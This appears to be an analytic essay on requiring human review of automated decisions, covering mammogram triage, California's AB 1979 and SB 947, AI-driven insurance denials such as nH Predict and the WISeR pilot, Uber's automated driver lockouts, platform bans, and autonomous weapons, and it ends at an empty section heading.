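Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested partial automation of mammogram reading on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Software marked low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found more cancers. Two radiologists also read every scan in the ordinary way, so no woman depended on the software alone. This second reading could reveal cancers in scans the software had cleared, but not cancers that the radiologists also missed.

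According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Vara obtained European certification in September for software that reports normal breast scans without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 countries but doesn't oblige screening programmes to use the software this way. A programme in the EU would also have to consider the GDPR's narrower exceptions for health data.

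Whether radiologists should still read scans that software has cleared depends on what they would find. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, and the software clears 6,000 of them, including four who have cancer. If a radiologist read all 6,000 scans and caught half of those cancers, she would find two. At the specificity in the Swedish trial, she would also recall about 90 healthy women for more tests, though probably fewer because these scans look clean. She might find more cancers by spending the same hours on the riskier scans.

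Two missed cancers still matter, and a programme that accepts them should know roughly how many there are. It can find out because many missed cancers appear within a few years. Scans that the software judges normal are therefore a good candidate for supervision instead of prior review. Somebody has to keep counting the cancers later found in women whom the software cleared, and radiologists should read a random sample of those women's scans.

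### California's rule on treatment

California has taken a much stricter approach to clinical work with AB 1979, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which will probably take effect on 1 January. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a hospital, clinic or doctor's office may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to instruct unlicensed staff in such work. When AI informs a patient's care, the organisation must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Reminders and routine paperwork are exempt. Doctors who violate the law answer to a state medical board, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice.

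California legislators softened AB 1979 between March and July. The March version would have banned AI from any activity that requires a professional's judgment (California Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). By late April, the bill instead required a professional to exercise independent judgment when approving any clinical decision based on the AI's output (California Assembly, *Assembly Third Reading*, 2026). By July, the professional only had to retain the ability to do so (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026).

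This last change matters because a doctor who accepts every recommendation within seconds arguably still has the ability to disagree, so her hospital could comply even if she never uses it. A licensing board could make the clause more effective by checking how long doctors spend on each case and whether they are free to disagree.

AB 1979's ban on software working independently is firmer, and it has no exception for software shown to work well. Interpreting a mammogram is normally a doctor's job, so a Californian clinic probably couldn't let software clear normal scans by itself, even after a trial showed that doing so found more cancers.

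### Whether such a rule could cost lives

*A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet from the California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, argues that the law keeps patient care decisions with licensed professionals. But if AI makes better decisions than doctors, requiring a doctor to decide could kill people. Suppose 10,000 patients urgently need a choice of treatment. Doctors using AI choose wrongly for 6% of them, AI alone chooses wrongly for 4%, and one wrong choice in ten is fatal. Requiring a doctor would then result in 20 more deaths.

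These numbers are invented, but they fit the shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found when AI was better than people at a task. The experiments they pooled covered many kinds of task, though, and a rule about treatment should be based on evidence about patients.

Evidence about treatment choices is harder to get than evidence about scans. The Karolinska researchers could compare AI, doctors and the two together because later tests can reveal which women had cancer. Nobody sees how Helen would have done on the treatment she didn't get. Researchers would need to assign patients at random to a doctor, AI or both and track their outcomes, because high scores on written cases can't replace that evidence. Helen may also prefer a slow recovery to a risky operation. Software could ask her which she prefers, but neither software nor a doctor should choose for her.

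AB 1979 would probably cause fewer deaths than the example suggests, because doctors remain free to follow the software every time. The rule does harm when a doctor overrides good advice, or when no doctor is available. The second problem seems more serious. In a rural clinic at night, the rule forbids AI from guiding an unlicensed worker through a task reserved for professionals, even if the patient must otherwise wait until morning.

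A better law would keep the ban as the default and let a regulator exempt a particular task once a good trial shows that patients do at least as well without a clinician. It would also have to address chatbots. AB 1979 extends medical confidentiality rules to companies that offer health chatbots, but its limits on clinical decisions apply to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Those limits do little to protect someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

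### How a prediction becomes a refusal

Like many older Americans, Helen has a Medicare Advantage plan, so her nursing care depends on her insurer. UnitedHealth, which sells such plans, is being sued over automated refusals of cover. Its subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a blog post by an industry critic, the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need.

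An estimate like this could end Helen's cover without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the software predicts a 17-day stay. Her care coordinator treats day 17 as the target and looks for signs that she is ready to go home. A company doctor who has never met her reads the target and the coordinator's notes, then signs the refusal. Nobody has asked whether Helen, who lives alone on the third floor, can manage the stairs. She must appeal, pay for the care herself or leave.

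The families suing UnitedHealth allege something similar. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. UnitedHealth says the tool, nH Predict, is only a guide. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies using it in place of physicians.

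No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two depend on UnitedHealth's documents, in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents on staff incentives, on its internal AI review board and on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors. It didn't have to disclose the source code. By August the lawyers had not questioned any witnesses under oath. The latest step, the same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

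### What the reversal rates show

The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts describe the first figure as a "90% error rate", although it covers only the refusals that somebody challenged.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024.

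| | Allegation in the lawsuit | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | nH Predict refusals | Refusals of admission by 19 insurers |
| Share appealed | About 0.2% | 18% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 90% | 95% |

naviHealth processed half of these requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals when patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

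The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed. This doesn't prove the allegations about nH Predict, because the findings concern admission and the lawsuit is mainly about stays that ended too early. For every 1,000 refusals, 820 went unchallenged and appeals corrected about 171. When nearly every appeal succeeds, the first review can't have been very good. Either the reviewer missed something in the file, or the file was incomplete and nobody rang the hospital.

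The court also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using a new contractor, naviHealth, and new software, nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth adopted both together, the timing can't show which caused the rise.

### A doctor's signature

Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. The plaintiffs allege that the system let company doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. The case is still open, and on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

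If the allegation is true, a law requiring a doctor to make each refusal would not have been enough, because a doctor signed them. California passed such a law, SB 1120, in 2024. It requires a physician or another qualified clinician to decide when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, and it bars software that relies solely on data about a group of patients. Washington, Texas and Arizona also have laws that stop AI alone from refusing care, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*.

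These laws rule out the crudest systems, but an insurer can still add a clinician who barely reviews the case, much like Leila's three-minute clerk. State laws may also do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides many state rules for those plans, and it overrode most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

A stronger rule would require a reason specific to the patient, as at Leila's bank, and a call to the treating doctor if the file is incomplete. Insurers would object that this takes time. They could save some of that time by letting software approve easy requests, because those approvals don't need a clinician.

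### Paying reviewers from the savings

The US government has created a similar problem in traditional Medicare, which used to require advance approval for very few procedures. On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, must ask a technology company first. The companies may use AI, but a human clinician has to review every refusal.

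AI companies in the Medicare pilot earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, according to Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Medicare agency, CMS, argues that this rewards companies for getting decisions right the first time, and says it can cut the pay of a company with a poor record or remove it from the pilot.

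The incentive to refuse looks stronger than CMS admits. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the company's share is 20%, so a refusal earns it $200. If 12% of patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, and all of them win, the company still keeps an average of $176 per wrong refusal. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Even a 10% cut would leave the company about $158. CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

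A clinician on the company's payroll doesn't remove that incentive. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also say that busy clinicians often defer to the software. Medicare reimburses the regional contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Paying WISeR's companies the same way would probably protect patients more than requiring a second signature.

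EFF's records show that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other procedures by 19.5%, relative to other states. The researchers don't know whether the care patients lost was wasteful or needed.

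Delays are easier to judge. In April, approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days instead of one to three, according to a report by the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from the state. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

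The WISeR pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could stop it sooner. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary funding law that kept the pilot going expires on 11 December.

If the pilot continues, CMS could treat a request as approved when a company misses its deadline. This is workable, because Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Medicare would pay for some procedures that patients didn't need, but the company would bear that cost if CMS deducted the payments from its fee. Helen needs a different protection because she is already in the nursing facility. Her insurer should keep paying until somebody independent has asked about the stairs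 and decided her appeal.

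## Dismissals, suspensions and account bans by large companies

In several American states, a clinician must sign off before an insurer can refuse care. Ride-hailing apps and social networks have often banned people without a person approving the decision, and Uber has received the largest penalty so far for doing this to workers.

### Uber's automatic lockouts

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked how its European drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It temporarily locked out drivers it flagged for fraud. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, some were flagged for apparently taking detours to raise the fare, and others for accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary lockout or, if they persisted, a permanent one.

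In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained about Uber to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator, the AP, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, explain that the AP found Uber had broken the law by letting software alone decide to deactivate drivers' accounts, and by not telling drivers enough about this.

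According to CNIL, the AP's reason was the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions, so the AP didn't have to settle how much review is enough. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't always require that, since a company that can show automation is necessary for a contract may offer human review afterwards.

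Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently removed a driver suspected of fraud without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent removal. It also said it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber ended the fraud lockouts in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022.

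The AP and Uber disagree about whether software removed drivers permanently. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. But this wording may only be a loose paraphrase of Uber's denial.

Uber can use the figure of 126 drivers to argue for a smaller fine, but at half an hour per driver, checking every one of those removals would have taken only 63 hours. The fraud lockouts may have affected many more people, though the AP hasn't published a count (PPC Land, 2026). Most suspensions were brief, but that is little comfort to any driver who still had to pay a week's rent on the car.

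When someone is removed for low ratings, a reviewer would have to do more than check the software's arithmetic. Suppose the cut-off is an average of 4.65 stars over the last 100 trips. A driver with 92 fives and 8 ones averages 4.68 and keeps working. If one of those fives had been a one, the average would be 4.64 and the driver would be removed. Both averages are correct, but a useful reviewer would also read the nine complaints, and might find that three were about the price.

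### When Uber did have reviewers

EU Law Analysis (2021) describes an Amsterdam case in which Uber defended some permanent removals of drivers by saying that staff on its "Operational Risk team" made the decision after receiving a fraud signal from the software. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found on the facts that the staff reviews were only a symbolic act, and held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions.

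The drivers did not get an explanation immediately after winning their case. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a court later penalised Uber for failing to explain the removal of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. The penalty grew by €4,000 for each further day of delay.

The 2023 ruling concerned a few drivers accused of fraud, so it doesn't prove what happened to drivers with low ratings. But it makes Uber's general assurance that a human reviewed permanent removals less persuasive without records of what the reviewers did.

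Uber has appealed against the new fine, according to PPC Land, and is still contesting the AP's fines from 2023 and 2024. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

Another Dutch class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), challenges the software that decides which driver gets each ride. The claimants say that it determines drivers' income with no human intervention and so violates Article 22. A person could not approve every ride offer while passengers wait, although one could have reviewed 126 removals. If the claimants win, the practical remedy would probably be to supervise the system as a whole, for example by regularly checking whether some drivers consistently get worse rides, and to give individual drivers a way to challenge such a pattern.

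### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Suppose Dev is a packer in a Californian warehouse, and software that scores packers' speed and punctuality recommends dismissing him.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), Dev's employer may not "rely solely" on the software to discipline or dismiss him. If the employer "primarily relies" on the software's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This is the strongest part of the law, because the employer can't dismiss Dev based on a score that nobody has confirmed.

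The reviewer may corroborate the decision with either the data behind the score or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or interviews. If Dev's scanner often fails to register parcels and the software therefore rates him as slow, a reviewer who checks only the scanner's records will find that they match the score. The line-up in Robert Williams's case had the same weakness. The word "corroborate" may also encourage reviewers to look for evidence against Dev rather than for him.

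When the employer tells Dev he has lost his job, it must also give him a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result, and it must name a contact for questions. Dev can then ask for a description of the data about him that the software used. He has no right under this law to make the employer reconsider, even if the description shows that the scanner was faulty.

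SB 947 also bans some uses of software whether or not a human is involved. An employer may not use it to infer characteristics such as religion or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. For example, a company couldn't use software to identify likely union organisers and then dismiss them, even if a manager checked the list first.

State officials enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might help Dev more than a penalty would. According to National Law Review (2026), workers cannot sue under the law itself, though they may try to bring claims under a separate California statute that lets employees enforce the labour code. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic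 management.

### What legislators removed

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025, objecting that it would require notices even about harmless tools. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that SB 7, which covered independent contractors as well as employees, would have required employers to give written notice before using software for employment decisions. Early notice matters to someone like Dev, who could have reported the faulty scanner in his first week if he had known that its records affected his job.

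SB 947 began as a narrower version of SB 7, and legislators then narrowed it further. The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB 947*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The middle column combines wording from several drafts.

| | Earlier drafts of SB 947 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
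| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| What triggers review | Output that assists the decision, later only output the employer primarily relies on | Output the employer primarily relies on |
| Reviewer's task | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or main input | No such limit |
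| Data the worker can get | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Worker's own claim for damages | Yes | No |

The change from "worker" to "employee" probably excludes most of the people in Ana's position. In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 22, which lets ride-hailing and delivery apps treat their drivers as independent contractors. A law against "robo bosses" therefore does little for these drivers, even though they are the workers most clearly managed by software.

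The change on customer ratings is almost as important. The final law lists "relevant online customer reviews" among the evidence a reviewer may use. An employer could presumably dismiss someone over a score based on customer ratings and then corroborate the score with reviews by the same customers.

### How much is "primarily"?

The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review expects litigation over it. The obvious test of which reason weighed most with the manager can miss what the software did.

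Suppose Dev's warehouse has 5,000 workers, and the software flags 110 of them. A manager opens those 110 files, finds at least six late arrivals in each, and dismisses 100 people for lateness. Another 600 workers were late just as often, but the software didn't flag them and nobody opened their files. The manager can truthfully say that the attendance records were the main reason for each dismissal, but the software determined which 110 of the 710 people with similar records were at risk of losing their jobs.

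Corroboration wouldn't reveal this, because Dev really was late six times. A better test would be whether he would probably have faced dismissal if the software hadn't flagged him. It would also cover some dismissals that a manager had considered carefully. That seems acceptable, because the employer would only have to corroborate a decision it should be able to justify anyway.

The burden of proof limits the harm from the vague wording. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules on review and notice. A cautious employer will therefore treat borderline cases as covered and keep a record of the review.

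But somebody has to bring a case first. If Dev's employer decides privately that the score was only a secondary reason, it won't send him the notice, and he may never learn that software was involved. Requiring notice whenever software contributed to a dismissal would largely solve this, even if the duty to corroborate stayed narrower.

### Europe's rule for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions and removals whatever role the software played, so the argument over "primarily" doesn't arise. The rule also covers self-employed workers, so Ana doesn't have to win a dispute about her employment status first. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

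Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that work as still under way in August. A directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce one against a private company until national law has adopted it. If Ana lives in a country that misses the deadline, she has to rely on Article 22, as the French drivers did, who waited six years between their complaint and the fine.

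The directive does not specify what the human must look at, so platforms may be tempted to set up another symbolic review. National legislators could prevent this by requiring the reviewer to hear from the worker, or to record evidence other than the score.

The directive's clause on suspensions also makes no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, a platform would need someone on duty to block the account, even at 3 a.m. A large company can afford that, and a person can read such a report in a minute. Requiring a person is harder to justify when a thief has just taken over an account, because the software may be protecting the driver's earnings. An automatic lock with a deadline measured in hours would be a sensible exception in that case.

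### Removed posts and banned users

Banned users often lose less than dismissed drivers, but some can lose a shop they run through Instagram or ten years of family photos in a Google account. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, and mostly relies on complaints to correct mistakes.

The platform must send the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Having staff monitor the complaints software without reading individual complaints seems to breach the second condition, because the software would still make each decision.

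All but the smallest platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023. Reviewing each decision for five minutes before it took effect would have required about 42,000 people working seven hours every day. Many of these decisions concerned spam or duplicate posts, so most of that work would have been pointless.

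The database is less useful for finding out how often software decides alone, because platforms classify their own decisions. X reported no automated decisions, and the researchers found more inconsistencies in its entries than in any other platform's.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems between 2024 and early 2026, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%. As with appeals against insurers, this isn't the error rate for all decisions, and it doesn't include mistakes that platforms failed to correct after a complaint. Platforms could estimate how many they missed by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints.

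### Wrongful bans

In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, accusing some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported that several got their accounts back only after its journalists contacted Meta. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook groups but denied having a wider problem with wrongful bans.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans were mistakes. A public complaint is weak evidence of a mistake on its own, since guilty users also complain. But if Meta reverses a ban after a journalist calls, having rejected an ordinary appeal, the appeal process probably missed something it could have found. The accusation of child abuse also makes these bans unusually harmful. A shop owner suspended for spam can tell customers why the shop has disappeared, but few would want to tell them about this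 accusation.

Human review of an accusation may not help. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photos, a human reviewer agreed, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost his email, phone number and photos.

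The reviewer could see the photos but not why they were taken. The nurse's message would have explained them, and the father was the obvious person to supply it. Before permanently banning someone over an accusation this serious, a platform should let them explain and have a person read the explanation. It should also reopen the case if the police clear the user, although police may close a case for reasons other than innocence.

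### The case for acting first

Human review before a decision takes effect would sometimes be much too slow. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them as people tried to upload them. Reviewing each copy for one minute would have taken 25,000 hours of work, and people could have watched and shared the copies still awaiting review.

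Software did this by matching copies to a known video. Platforms detect known child abuse images in a similar way, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints from images that trained staff have already identified. A match is strong evidence about the image, so reviewing it again adds little. With a new image, software has to judge what it shows, and it can get this wrong, as it did with the father's photos. Hiding a new image immediately is still reasonable, since a mistaken removal does far less harm than leaving real abuse online. The case for permanently closing the account without hearing from the user is much weaker.

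Fraud and spam also require fast action. Someone who hijacks an advertising account keeps spending the owner's money while a reviewer reads the file. Someone registering thousands of fake accounts can create them faster than staff can examine them. In both cases, a temporary block prevents most of the harm, and a genuine user can often remove it by proving who they are.

Human review can also injure the reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said that the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 violent or abusive images a day. If a human had to approve every removal, a staff of 100 would each have to look at 1,000 images a day. If staff reviewed only the removals that users complained about, and users complained about 2% of them, the whole staff would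 have to look at 2,000.

This is a good reason to automate removals that match known material and to blur images until a reviewer needs the detail, but not to automate the review of every complaint about a ban. Many complaints depend on the user's explanation, or on whether somebody else had control of the account, which a reviewer can often check without looking at the image again. Until the reviewer has finished checking, the platform can keep the account locked but should preserve its contents, so that a wrongly banned user doesn't lose ten years of photos.

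## Weapons and driverless vehicles

Weapons that pick their own targets and cars that drive themselves can both kill people without anyone approving the action. Unlike the wrongful closure of an online account, a death can't be reversed. Many governments want a treaty that keeps humans in control of the weapons, while several American cities allow taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. There are good reasons to hold both positions, even though they look inconsistent.

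### What control over a weapon means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. The user may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI. An anti-personnel mine, for example, explodes when someone steps on it. Most countries have joined a treaty banning these mines, though several of Russia's neighbours recently left it.

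Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. No treaty defines it, but most versions require the user to know what the weapon will attack, to limit where and for how long it operates, and to be able to call it off.

| | She marks one artillery gun on video, and a drone flies the last 500 metres alone | She sends 20 drones to attack anyone carrying a rifle |
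|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | Yes | Only a description |
| Knows the place | To within a few metres | Somewhere in 40 square kilometres |
| Knows the time | Within a minute | At some point in six hours |
| Can call it off | Not if the enemy jams the signal | Perhaps, if she notices a mistake in time |

The attack on the gun meets most of these requirements. Armies want drones that can finish an attack alone because jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. The rifle patrol case meets almost none of the requirements, even if the commander has a working recall button.

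US policy uses a looser standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where the drones go and what they may attack, without controlling what each one does afterwards. American officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it's hard to say what would count as a violation. The directive doesn't ban the rifle patrol, although senior officials would generally have to approve such a weapon before developers build it and again before troops use it.

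### Whether a machine may choose a person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, but he finds no suitable candidate when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander didn't control its choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

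The commander seems easier to blame than Sparrow allows. Someone who fires an inaccurate rocket towards a town can't control where it lands, but we still hold them responsible for firing it. An army, as an organisation, can also answer for its weapons, much as the parole service can for its scores. Sparrow's argument is strongest when the commander had good reason to trust a weapon that then did something nobody expected.

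In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow put more weight on the idea that even enemies are owed recognition as human beings, which a machine can't give. The International Committee of the Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. This objection doesn't depend on error rates, but it may also apply to artillery, whose crews kill people they never see.

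The ICRC also makes the practical objection that the laws of war are difficult to follow with a weapon whose effects attackers can't predict. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Suppose 5,000 people live in the area of the rifle patrol, and 100 of them are fighters. If the drones recognise 90% of the fighters and mistake 2% of the civilians for fighters, they will attack 90 fighters and 98 civilians. Tanks are easier to recognise, because few civilian vehicles look like them. A person's legal status can also change within seconds, since attackers must spare a fighter who surrenders.

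The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that we should compare these weapons with real soldiers. Frightened soldiers fire too early and angry ones take revenge, whereas a robot doesn't need to protect itself and can wait until its target is identified with more certainty. Arkin points to a US Army survey from 2006, in which about 10% of troops in Iraq admitted hitting civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. If machines did kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But Arkin's argument is about what machines might achieve, and he has favoured a moratorium until they can. Soldiers also sometimes refuse unlawful orders, which a machine might carry out.

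### Where the talks stand

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

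The experts who draft the instrument will also recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reports that the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on the call for negotiations that 163 states made in a General Assembly committee in October.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines. No single country could then block it, but the countries most likely to use these weapons probably wouldn't sign it.

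US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a separate understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi after they met in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an offensive and then releases thousands of drones to choose their own targets would satisfy the second version but not the first.

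No written statement from the talks records either version. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent didn't make clear whether the two governments had agreed on any written mechanism. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

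The US military is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the military have not passed.

### When an AI company refuses

AI companies can also restrict military use through their contracts. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its Claude models to be used for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could presumably have used Claude in them under its proposed wording.

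In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them as "illegal and baseless", finding that the government had punished the company for its views (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

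On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

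The Pentagon argues that private companies shouldn't constrain military action, which is a serious objection because voters can't remove a company's managers. Anthropic says it objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough. Unlike Sparrow's objection, this one could disappear as the models improve. Anthropic's refusal also protects nobody if a competitor accepts the contract. Contract terms may delay a dangerous use, but they don't adequately replace a law.

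### A monitor who stopped watching

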